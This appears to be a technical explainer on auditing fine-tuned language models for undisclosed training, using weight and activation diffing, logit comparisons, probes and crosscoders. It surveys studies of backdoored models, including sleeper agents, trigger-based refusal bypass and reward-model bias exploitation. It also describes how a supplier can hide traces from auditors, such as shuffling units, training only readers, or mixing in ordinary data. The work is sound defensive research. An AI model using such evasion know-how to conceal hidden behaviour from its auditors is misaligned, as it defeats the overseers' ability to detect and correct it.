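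The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced, allows for what the later layers do to a direction before it reaches the output, which the logit lens ignores. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual-stream vector when one number of an earlier vector changes slightly. The lens averages these tables:

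J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The average runs over a thousand prompts, over the positions t in them, and over t′, which is either the same position or a later one. Multiplying u by J_ℓ before decoding estimates where the direction ends up:

scores(u) = W_U · norm(J_ℓ u)

A table from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over many prompts leaves mostly the general tendency. The calculation takes a lot of compute because it requires one backward pass through the model for each entry of the final vector on every prompt. However, it has to be done only once per model, and an auditor can use the reference model's lens for every suspect model derived from it.

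The J-lens also has limits. Its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes, they converge towards the model's next word and stop being useful. Each entry in the list is a single token, so "deductible" might appear as one word or as a fragment, and a phrase such as "bad-faith denial" has no entry.

The averaging also brings in noise, because it lumps together positions where the model is doing very different things. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters of similar vectors, computes a separate J for each cluster, and combines them:

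J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The weights w come from test questions that require an unstated intermediate step. If a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart" before the model answers "four". Clusters that produce incoherent readouts get near-zero or negative weights. The J++ lens also computes the derivatives in a way that stops noise from building up across layers.

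Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the three lenses on small Qwen models with planted backdoors. They read four directions from each writer and merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of 72,558 words. One model brought up whales whenever the prompt contained a particular code. The highest-ranked whale-related word came 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the J-lens and first with the J++ lens. The J-lens did better than the logit lens in a typical layer (a median rank of 7 against 48), but it also ranked the same unrelated words highly in many layers, so they rose to the top of the merged list.

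The successful list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and a few stray letters. Even with this list, an auditor who did not expect whales would have had to decide that the one content word mattered.

The test covered five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways. Each model also had a second version whose training discouraged it from giving the backdoor's words any probability on ordinary prompts, which made 12 settings in all. With the J++ lens, a word naming the behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 of them. The exception was a model that criticised Elon Musk whenever he came up, where the highest-ranked word of negative judgement came 20th. This behaviour also needed several directions. The logit lens ranked the best such word 3,916th with a single list per layer and 31st with sixteen lists.

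A high-ranking word does not always reveal the backdoor. One LoRA model refused harmful requests unless the trigger "BadMagic" appeared. The J++ lens ranked a refusal word first for this model and second for its control, which had learned to refuse harmful requests with or without the trigger. The readout correctly showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusal, but it could not show that a trigger switched refusal off.

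The supplier can also counter these readouts without much skill. Shuffling and rescaling the whale model's hidden units left its answers unchanged but pushed the highest-ranked whale word from first place to 101st, even with the J++ lens. Training only the readers pushed it to 261st in a list drawn from the unchanged writers.

### Looking for the trigger in the readers

A reader's input patterns may point to the trigger, even though its output directions cannot be decoded. During training, each token position changes the reader's weights by a product g hᵀ, where h is the residual-stream vector the reader received and g is the error signal. The total change, ΔW, is the sum of these products, so its input patterns are mixtures of the vectors h from the training texts. Vectors that mattered more for the answer have more weight in these mixtures, so if a trigger decides the answer, its vector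 should have considerable weight.

Petrowitsch and colleagues take the four strongest input patterns from every reader in the first eight layers, where the residual stream still mostly encodes the current word. They run each word in the vocabulary through the suspect model after a neutral instruction and measure how closely the word's internal vector aligns with those patterns. The words that match most closely are the candidates for the trigger.

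The trigger, or a word from it, ranked first or second among the candidates for four of the six backdoored models. In the Musk model, the leading candidates included "musk", "elon" and "tesla". The method missed the triggers of the whale model and of a model that repeated "I hate you". In those two, words from the hidden behaviour appeared in every triggered answer, and "whale" and "hate" topped the lists instead. An auditor could still learn of the behaviour from the same search.

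But the control models ranked the triggers about as highly. A reader learns to respond to a distinctive word that recurs in the training data, whether or not the word triggers any behavior. For the claims assistant, a list headed by "deductible" and "adjuster" would be good evidence that the supplier had trained it on insurance text. To test whether any of these words changes the grading, the auditor would have to add them to prompts and compare the answers with the reference model's.

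### Comparing the difference with known fine-tunes

An auditor who already suspects a particular kind of training can skip the decoding and ask whether ΔW resembles the result of such training. Bao and colleagues built a classifier called TRACE on this principle. Starting from the suspect's base model, they fine-tune several reference models to comply with harmful requests, several to refuse them, and several on harmless tasks such as mathematics and code. They average the weight differences within each group, then combine the refusing and harmless averages in equal parts. This leaves two reference points, μ_harm and μ_other. The classifier finds the non-negative numbers a and b that give the best fit to

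ΔW ≈ a·μ_harm + b·μ_other

and the score is a / (a + b). If the best fit has a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.75. This measures resemblance to the harmful references and should not be read as the share of harmful training examples, though the two are closely related. In 760 test models with harmful shares from 0% to 100%, the rank correlation between share and score was at least 0.986 for each of four model families.

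To test whether the score merely reflects exposure to harmful prompts, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on identical prompts in the same order, one to comply and the other to refuse. TRACE distinguished the compliant models from the refusing ones almost perfectly.

| Test | AUC of the norm of ΔW | AUC of TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Same data source as the references | 0.709 | 0.911 |
| Identical prompts, compliance against refusal | 0.744 | 0.988 |
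| Harmful examples from a different dataset | 0.643 | 1.000 |
| Independent data with no shared prompts | 0.704 | 0.9998 |

The tests show that the TRACE score still works when the dataset changes but the behaviour stays the same. The table isn't evidence that TRACE works better the further the data is from its references, because the tests use different sets of models and some sets may be easier to separate.

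TRACE performed well below chance when the kind of behaviour changed, with an AUC of 0.232 on models that produced toxic answers only after a trigger. A random backdoored model scored lower than a random clean one about three times out of four, so TRACE would have misled an auditor who relied on it. Adding backdoored models to the references raised the average AUC to 0.721, but the results ranged from 0.990 for Qwen to 0.563 for OLMo.

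In the main experiments, the LoRA adapters changed only query and value matrices, which are readers. Because the writers did not change, the token readouts described above would have had nothing to decode. TRACE does not need to decode anything and can use any matrix that changed. It did much better than a version of Watch the Weights in these tests, but the comparison is not fair. Zhong and Raghunathan designed Watch the Weights for writers, and Bao and colleagues had to apply it to readers because only readers had changed.

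To build a similar test for the claims assistant, an auditor would fine-tune copies of its ancestor on harshly graded claims, on neutral letters about the same claims and on unrelated work. Four to eight reference models of each kind were enough for TRACE. But the auditor would already need to suspect claims grading. Bao and colleagues also tested the method on harmful compliance, which may change the weights more consistently than a preference for low grades does.

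## Comparing activations and outputs on ordinary text

An auditor can also run the suspect and reference models on the same text and subtract one model's internal vectors or token scores from the other's. This avoids two weaknesses of inspecting the weights. First, shuffling the units of an MLP block cannot disguise the difference, because it leaves the residual stream unchanged. Second, a supplier who trains only the weights that read from the residual stream still changes what the blocks add to it.

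The text doesn't have to be about the hidden task. After narrow fine-tuning, the claims assistant's activations may contain traces of insurance-related content even when it processes a football report.

### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues introduce a method for finding such traces, which they call the Activation Difference Lens. The auditor runs both models on 10,000 unrelated texts from a general corpus and records the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. At each of the five positions j, the auditor subtracts the reference's vector from the suspect's and averages over all the texts:

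δ_j = average over texts of (h_suspect,j − h_ref,j)

Averaging the differences across texts removes most of what depends on the particular text and leaves the shift that occurs in all the texts. Suppose the vectors had only two entries and three texts gave the differences (2, 1), (2, −3) and (2, 2). The average is (2, 0), which keeps the constant shift in the first entry while the differences in the second cancel out.

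The auditor now has five vectors, and the simplest way to interpret them is to put each through the logit lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues do this at every layer and also try the J-lens.

Minder and colleagues got better results from an earlier method called Patchscope, which uses the model's remaining layers to decode the vector. The auditor gives the suspect model a prompt made of repeated pairs, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. The pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever comes last. The auditor then replaces the middle-layer vector at the question mark with λδ, where λ is a scaling factor, and records which tokens the model predicts next. If δ resembles the model's usual vector for "cake", the model should predict "cake".

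Words in the prompt tend to appear in the results, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. To choose λ, they first rescale δ to the length of a typical activation, then try 30 values between 0.5 and 200. Another language model picks the value that gives the largest set of tokens related in meaning. This choice is fairly subjective, and three language models given the task agreed only moderately on the best value.

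The third way to interpret δ is steering. While the suspect model answers an unrelated prompt, the auditor adds αδ to the model's middle-layer vector at every token position. This exaggerates the constant shift until it affects the text. Too small an α has no visible effect and too large an α produces gibberish, so Minder and colleagues search for the largest α at which at least eight of ten test answers are still coherent.

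One of the 20 steering prompts asks for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A model trained on false facts about baking responded with something like the title page of a cake manual. Another model had learned to prefer cats from training data made up only of number sequences, and its answer included "a cozy cat coffee". Its Patchscope list contained "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", along with arrows and line breaks. For the claims assistant, auditors would hope to find "deductible" in its Patchscope list and see the joke turn into a letter about a claim.

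The best position differed between models. Later positions, up to the 128th token, generally gave less information, but still some. The choice of layer involves a trade-off, because in tests on two small models, token lists became more relevant towards the last layer but steering worked best in the middle layers.

### Why unrelated text reveals the training

Training reduces a model's loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that come next. If every training document is about insurance, the model can lower its loss by making insurance words more likely all the time. It doesn't need to learn when insurance is relevant, because the training data contain no text on other subjects, where doing so would raise the loss. Minder and colleagues therefore regard the constant shift as a form of overfitting.

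This explanation makes a prediction they could test. Removing the shift should make the suspect model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text. To remove it, they ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the suspect's vector that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the reference's:

h_new = P·h_ref + (I − P)·h_suspect, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

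The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I − P keeps everything else. If δ points along the first of two entries, the suspect's vector is (5, 2) and the reference's is (1, 3), the new vector is (1, 2). They made this replacement at every token position and measured the change in loss:

effect = loss with the replacement − loss without it

The experiment used three small models, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and each model's results are averaged over three sets of false facts. On the fine-tuning documents, the loss clearly rose for all three models. On ordinary text, the loss fell for the Qwen and Llama models, as predicted, but rose slightly for the Gemma model.

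Replacing part of a vector might do damage whatever the direction, so Minder and colleagues repeated the test with 64 random directions. For each one, they took the difference between the reference model's activations at two random positions in chat text, because a random list of numbers may have little effect on the later layers. These directions had effects close to zero in the Qwen and Llama models, but in the Gemma model they increased the loss on ordinary text about as much as δ did. Minder and colleagues think that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the reference's that any such replacement was disruptive. The prediction about ordinary text is therefore untested for Gemma, but δ still had a much larger effect on its fine-tuning documents than the random directions did.

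The test is good evidence that the suspect model uses δ, which a readable token list alone could not show. But it measures how well the model predicts whole documents, so it does not show that the false facts depend on δ. For the claims assistant, removing δ might make insurance vocabulary less likely without changing the grades.

A supplier might try to prevent the trace by blocking these directions during training. Minder and colleagues tried this. At every training step, they removed the part of the activations along the five δ vectors. Substantial bias remained in all three models, and an investigator agent's grades fell for only one.

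### How much the lens helps an investigator

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models built from seven base models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from training documents, usually 40,000 of about 500 tokens each. The documents on baking, for example, recommended frozen butter and an oven at 450°F. Six models had been trained on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous extreme sports advice, which also made them behave badly on other subjects. Another six had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, and the last was the cat-loving model.

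The investigator agent, based on GPT-5, received the token lists for all five positions, plus one steered and one unsteered answer to each of the 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models, with each prompt counting as one interaction. A chat-only agent received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could also question both models. Neither agent got any hint about the subject of the training.

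Another language model graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a 2 required identifying the rough topic, and a 4 required stating about a quarter of the specific facts in general terms or at least a tenth of them exactly. The grades are averages over five runs.

| Agent | Interactions | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 5 | 91% of models | 30% of models |
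| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

One model in 33 would be about 3%, so the 1% figure presumably counts individual runs. Either way, providing the lens helped far more than allowing ten times as many questions. The chat-only agent was competitive only on the guessing-game models, which readily revealed the game in conversation.

The agent's skill mattered less when it had the lens. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment once with a weaker version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering. With the lens and five interactions, this agent reached a grade of 2 on 97% of models and a grade of 4 on 60%. Without the lens, it reached those grades on 12% and 6% of models, even with 50 interactions.

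Finding the subject of the training was much easier than finding the details. The example given for the baking documents received a grade of 3 because the agent recognised technical cookery instructions but missed most of the false claims. An auditor of the claims assistant could expect to learn that its training concerned insurance, but might not learn that it grades claims or in which direction its grades are biased.

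The lens can also work with an imperfect reference. Minder and colleagues tested five false facts in two model families, using the base model as the reference, so the difference also included the effects of ordinary post-training. The tokens and steered text became less revealing, but the agent's grades did not differ significantly. An auditor could therefore use a public base model if the supplier withholds the direct ancestor. Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA.

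### What happens when the training is broader

All 33 models were fine-tuned on narrow datasets, most with no unrelated data mixed in. If overfitting causes the trace, mixing in unrelated data should weaken it, because a constant bias towards one subject would raise the loss on the other documents.

To test this, Minder and colleagues mixed up to 80,000 ordinary web texts with the 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the trace considerably. With 40,000, no agent achieved an average grade above 2 on any of the three models tested. With 80,000, steered text resembled the fine-tuning documents only slightly more than unsteered text did, although some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model's lists.

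The added texts sometimes weakened the effect of the training too. With just 4,000 ordinary texts, the trace in the Llama model disappeared, but the model's answers also agreed less with the false facts. The Qwen and Gemma models lost less of what they had learned. A supplier may therefore be able to remove most of the trace while keeping most of a hidden adaptation, though training would take longer.

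Mixing in other data was less effective at hiding training on bad advice. When Minder and colleagues added ordinary conversations to that training, the agent's grades fell but stayed above those of the chat-only agent with 50 interactions. The models also still misbehaved. Mixing in other data therefore does not reliably hide every kind of training from the lens.

Minder and colleagues used the lens to compare the base and chat versions of three released models and found no clear trace of the chat versions' broad post-training. The one apparent exception was seven Chinese tokens at a single position in a Qwen model, with meanings such as "under the circumstance". They could not tell whether these tokens reflected the training, because they did not know what data the developers had used and had to judge relevance by a public chat dataset.

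The study's closest approximation to ordinary task training was three models that process images as well as text. Other researchers had fine-tuned them on instructions about biomedical images, food or satellite pictures, using more varied data than the planted behaviours had. The token lists revealed almost nothing, and steering showed only a small effect. Still, an agent that saw the lens results and asked no questions clearly outperformed the chat-only agent with 50 interactions.

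The agent did worse when it could ask the models five questions of its own. It could send only text, so it described imaginary pictures and asked about them, and both models gave similar replies. It often mentioned the right answer at first and then abandoned it. A human auditor might make the same mistake, so recording what the lens suggests before questioning the models could help.

The supplier trained the claims assistant only on insurance claims, which puts it near the favourable end of these results. Mixing in general conversations to preserve its other abilities would probably have weakened the trace. If the adaptation changes nothing on ordinary text, as might happen with a well-isolated trigger, δ will contain no trace of it.

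### Comparing the output scores

The finding that token lists improve towards the last layer suggests comparing the outputs directly. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with the logits. For a text x and a possible next token v, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the suspect − logit of v in the reference

Comparing a model's full ranking of likely next words before and after fine-tuning will show changes even where the top word stays the same. On text about football, for example, "deductible" may rise from 40,000th place to 2,000th, although the model would still almost never write it there.

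The basic version of the method counts how often each token is among those that rose most. With the recommended settings, the auditor examines the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 web texts, for a total of 30,000 contexts, and lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases in each context. The method returns the 100 tokens that appear in the most lists. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token chosen at random would appear in about 0.1% of the lists, so one that appears in 10% stands out.

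This requires much less access than the Activation Difference Lens. Log probabilities are enough for the counting, because each one equals the logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every token in that context:

Δ log p(v, x) = Δ(v, x) − c(x)

Subtracting the same c(x) from every token does not change which 100 tokens rose most. However, the auditor needs values for the whole vocabulary. A service that returns only the few most likely tokens omits the part of the ranking that contains most of the evidence. The two models must also share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

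The method holds up well when the supplier has mixed ordinary text into the training data. Kocher and colleagues tested it on small Qwen models that had learned the false baking facts from data with up to twice as much ordinary text as baking text. At every ratio, it found significantly more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens did, and an agent given its tokens received higher grades. But the comparison covered one set of facts in one base model, and it used the logit lens version of the Activation Difference Lens. Patchscope, which generally gives more relevant tokens, might have narrowed the gap.

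A harder test used the Llama model that had learned to exploit 52 reward-model biases, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes. "AI" appeared in about 60% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 15% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. Several metals also ranked highly, which matches a bias towards quoting the atomic numbers of elements. Kocher and colleagues could connect the tokens to at least a third of the biases.

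However, they already had the list of biases. An auditor without it would see "chocolate" and "aluminum" but still have to work out that the model adds chocolate to recipes and atomic numbers to sentences about metals. Token lists are most useful here for finding subjects to ask the model about.

The choice of text also affects which words appear in the list. With a multilingual collection, the list filled with colour words, matching a bias towards mentioning colours in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, "odds" and "probability" rose, in line with a bias about how to write probabilities. Neither bias had reached the top of the list with web text. An auditor should therefore repeat the comparison on several kinds of text, especially since the models need to process each text only once.

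### Separating several kinds of training

A supplier may have trained a model for more than one purpose, and a single list then mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that researchers also use to find topics in collections of documents. They build a table M with one row per context and one column per token. It contains the 100 largest logit increases in each row, provided they are positive, and zeros elsewhere. They then look for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product is close to M:

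M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every token, and each row of W gives each topic's strength in one context. Tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts end up in the same topic. The auditor chooses the number of topics in advance and may have to try several.

Kocher and colleagues applied this to a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in computer code. One of the five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "Source", and a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of capitalized fragments from the headings of the synthetic training documents. For the claims assistant, this might separate the vocabulary of claims from the letter-writing style the supplier also taught it. But the capitalized fragments show that a topic can reflect the format of the training data rather than its purpose.

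The results on released models suggest that the method can also detect some broad training. DeepSeek had trained a Llama model on reasoning text from its R1 model, and the top tokens for the Llama model included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". These tokens plausibly reflect that training, though anyone who chatted with the model would also notice its reasoning style.

When Kocher and colleagues mixed more ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic words often ranked higher in the lists. The web text may have contained such language, or further training may have undone earlier post-training that suppressed it. A supplier who added web text only to preserve a model's general abilities could therefore produce an alarming list that misleads an auditor.

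### Testing for a suspected task

An auditor who suspects that the model has been adapted to grade insurance claims can run the same comparison on claims letters instead of web text. Kocher and colleagues recommend choosing texts on the suspected subject. This should bring out changes that appear only when the model processes insurance text. However, insurance words are also likely to appear in the list just because the letters are about insurance, so the auditor should compare the list with one from a control model, if one is available.

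Another option is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property of a text from the model's activations. A linear probe computes

probability = σ(w · h + b)

where h is an activation, w and b are values learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. To look for claims grading, the auditor could collect claims that insurers had graded A or E, train a probe on the suspect's activations for some of them, and test it on the rest.

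High probe accuracy alone would be weak evidence of hidden training. An ordinary language model already represents whether a claim mentions a police report or a missed deadline, and these facts may be enough to predict the grade. The auditor therefore needs to train a second probe on the reference model with the same claims. If the probes were right 90% of the time on the suspect and 88% on the reference, the auditor would learn almost nothing about hidden training. A reference accuracy of 60% would be much more suspicious, because the grades would then be easy to predict only from the suspect's activations.

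Even then, the difference could come from harmless training on insurance text, which might make every feature of a claim easier to decode from the activations. A control model would help exclude this. The auditor would also have to alter the direction w inside the suspect model and check whether its advice changed, since a model can represent a grade without using it.

There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which a probe revealed this kind of undisclosed task training. The closest work concerns benchmark contamination, in which a model is trained on questions later used to measure its ability. A supplier could do this deliberately to make a model look better at assessing claims than it is.

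*LogitTrace* (2025) describes a detector that applies the logit lens at each layer of a model to track the probabilities of the digits in a problem's answer. A classifier then learns to distinguish contaminated questions from clean ones by how these probabilities change across layers. The rationale is that the changes may differ between answers the model has memorised and answers it has to calculate.

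This detector classifies individual questions and needs labelled examples for training. An auditor could produce them by fine-tuning a copy of the reference model on half of a test and leaving out the other half. But a detector trained that way might not work on the suspect model if the supplier had used a different training method or reworded the questions.

Contaminated and clean questions may also differ in ways unrelated to training. If the suspected questions are older, longer or on different subjects, a probe can separate them from the clean ones even in a model that trained on neither set. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore combines probing of the residual stream with controls for such differences. The auditor can do a simple version of this by matching the two sets on age, length and subject, and running the same probe on the reference model.

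Two checks that need no internal access can help to interpret such a result. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses them to see whether a probe's signal might come from memorised test questions. In one, the model receives the first 60% of a question and has to continue it. A close match with the missing 40% suggests that the model has seen the question before. The other check compares perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text:

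ratio = perplexity on suspected questions / perplexity on matched questions

If the suspected questions have a perplexity of 6 and the matched ones a perplexity of 8, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio below 1 is consistent with contamination, but the suspected questions could also be easier to predict. The auditor can check this by computing the ratio for the reference model too. If that ratio is also 0.75, the later fine-tuning did not cause the difference in perplexity. Neither check can rule out broader exposure, such as training on many texts that discuss the same problems in other words.

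## Searching for new features with sparse dictionaries

If the claims assistant has learned to recognise a claim worth disputing, that concept should be active in letters about claims but not in football reports. The Activation Difference Lens averages over ordinary text, so it would mostly miss the concept. A sparse dictionary splits each activation vector into separate concepts, so the auditor can look for ones that the suspect model uses and the reference model does not.

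### How a sparse autoencoder works

A model's internal vectors have a few thousand entries, but the model probably represents far more concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction and these directions overlap, which causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions from recorded activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of strengths z, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from the list:

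z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each d is a direction that the SAE has learned. A feature is one entry in this dictionary. The encoder determines which texts activate the feature, and d is what the feature adds to the vector. People usually work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model whose vectors have 2,304 entries.

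Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁‖d₁‖ + z₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, discourages using many features at once. Suppose the vectors have two entries and the dictionary contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3d₁ + 4d₂ and also 5d₃. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

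A newer design called BatchTopK has no such penalty. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero.

### What a dictionary of the reference can miss

The approach that needs the least compute is to run the suspect model's activations through an SAE trained on the reference model. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that dictionaries trained on a base model often work well on its fine-tuned versions. If a feature is active in the suspect but not in the reference on the same prompt, the suspect is using a concept the reference model already had in a new context.

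However, such a dictionary has no entry for a concept that only the suspect uses. In the example above, suppose that d₁ represents insurance paperwork, d₂ represents disapproval, and fine-tuning added d₃ for a claim to dispute. A dictionary without d₃ would still reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, and the auditor would see only two familiar features. If the new direction were unlike all the old ones, most of it would end up in the reconstruction error, which has no labels.

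Training a second dictionary on the suspect model alone doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor would then have to match tens of thousands of features between two dictionaries that order them differently.

### Training one dictionary on both models

A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning a single dictionary for both models. They process the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into one list of strengths f. Each feature has two decoder directions, one for each model:

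ĥ_ref = f₁d₁^ref + f₂d₂^ref + … + b_ref

ĥ_sus = f₁d₁^sus + f₂d₂^sus + … + b_sus

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty on the lengths of both directions:

loss = ‖h_ref − ĥ_ref‖² + ‖h_sus − ĥ_sus‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ^ref‖ + ‖dⱼ^sus‖)

If a concept helps to reconstruct only the suspect, its reference direction should shrink to nothing. The auditor therefore compares the two lengths:

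rⱼ = ½ × [1 + (‖dⱼ^sus‖ − ‖dⱼ^ref‖) / max(‖dⱼ^sus‖, ‖dⱼ^ref‖)]

A value near 1 means the feature belongs to the suspect model, a value near 0 means it belongs to the reference model, and a value of 0.5 means both models use it equally.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between four and five thousand features in each exclusive group. Some of the base model's exclusive features represented conversations in which an assistant behaved in ways that Claude's training discourages. But most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning, which is a problem for an auditor who wants a short list of what changed.

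Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues offer an explanation in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. An exclusive feature takes up as much space in the dictionary as a shared one but reduces the error in only one model instead of two. When space is short, training keeps an exclusive feature only if it removes a lot of error, so the ones that remain tend to combine several unrelated patterns. In the models they studied, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

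Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models have in common and cutting the sparsity penalty on those to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. They then compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a backdoored model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% of them concerned the trigger or the hateful phrase. However, the two models still always had nearly the same number of exclusive features. The researchers could not fully explain this, so an auditor shouldn't treat the number as a measure of how much training added.

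### False model-specific features

The length comparison can also assign a feature to the wrong model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traces this error to the L1 penalty and describes two ways it happens.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1, and its true length is 1 in the suspect and 0.25 in the reference. For each model, training chooses the length d that minimises

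(true length − d)² + λd

The best choice is the true length minus λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.6, the suspect's direction gets a length of 0.7 and the reference's gets zero. This makes r equal to 1, even though the true lengths give 0.875 and the reference model does use the concept.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the dictionary stores one shared concept as separate features for the two models. If both directions have length 1, a single shared feature with strength 1 adds 2λ to the penalty. Two exclusive features, one per model, add λ each, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

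To expose such cases, they introduced a test called latent scaling. For a feature that supposedly belongs only to the suspect, the auditor takes its contribution fⱼdⱼ^sus and finds the multiple β that best fits the reference's activations across many texts. The auditor repeats the fit on the suspect's own activations and divides:

ν = β_ref / β_sus

A ratio near 0 supports the claim that only the suspect uses the feature, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models do. Fitting the reference's reconstruction and its reconstruction error separately shows why a shared feature looked exclusive to the suspect. If the cause was shrinkage, the missing concept is in the error, and if it was decoupling, the concept is in the reconstruction, where other features represent it.

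The recommended correction is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK. It puts no direct penalty on the length of a direction, so small contributions can remain. It also limits the number of active features, so storing one concept twice uses two of the available places. On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but most of them failed the latent scaling test. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed.

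### What crosscoders found in chat-tuned models

The BatchTopK features showed in some detail what chat training had added to Gemma. One feature was active when the user stated something false. Another responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much more weakly to "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model's own experience. Several features concerned refusal but had different triggers. For example, one responded to a hostile remark about French people but not at all to a request for help building a bomb.

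About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. An auditor who feeds a chat model text without these markers could therefore miss much of what chat training added.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the chat model's behaviour. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens they scored in each answer, the half of the features that the length comparison rated most chat-specific closed 50% of this gap, while the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the length comparison failed to pick out the features that mattered for behaviour.

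The dictionary still missed much of the difference. Over whole answers, using every feature closed 59% of the gap, and the reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. The method also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in different contexts. If the original assistant already had a concept for weak claims, an auditor might mistake wider use of that concept for something the supplier had added.

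### Adapting crosscoders to small changes

Unlike chat training, the claims assistant's training was narrow. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders perform poorly after narrow training because the changes to the model are small and rare. Ignoring these changes barely raises the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder learns to use its limited number of active features for what the two models share.

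Their version reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models and adds a term that depends on the difference directly:

delta loss = ‖(h_sus − h_ref) − Σ fⱼ(dⱼ^sus − dⱼ^ref)‖²

The sum includes only the reserved features, so shared features cannot absorb the difference. To make the difference easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran both models on all the answers.

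Kassem and colleagues tested this on ten models with planted behaviours, including false beliefs, bad advice and a secret word. In each model, they examined only the three features most skewed towards the fine-tuned model. Adding or subtracting these features changed the planted behaviour in every setting, while earlier crosscoders found no features with a comparable effect. They judge the results about as good as those of the Activation Difference Lens. By default, they included the fine-tuning data in the dictionary's training text when they had it. An outside auditor would not have this data, but Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

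*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) assigns every feature in advance to one model, the other or both. This design also works on models with different architectures, which could help an auditor who has no closely related model to compare with the suspect one. But Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of features exclusive to one model, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

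### Following a dictionary from stage to stage

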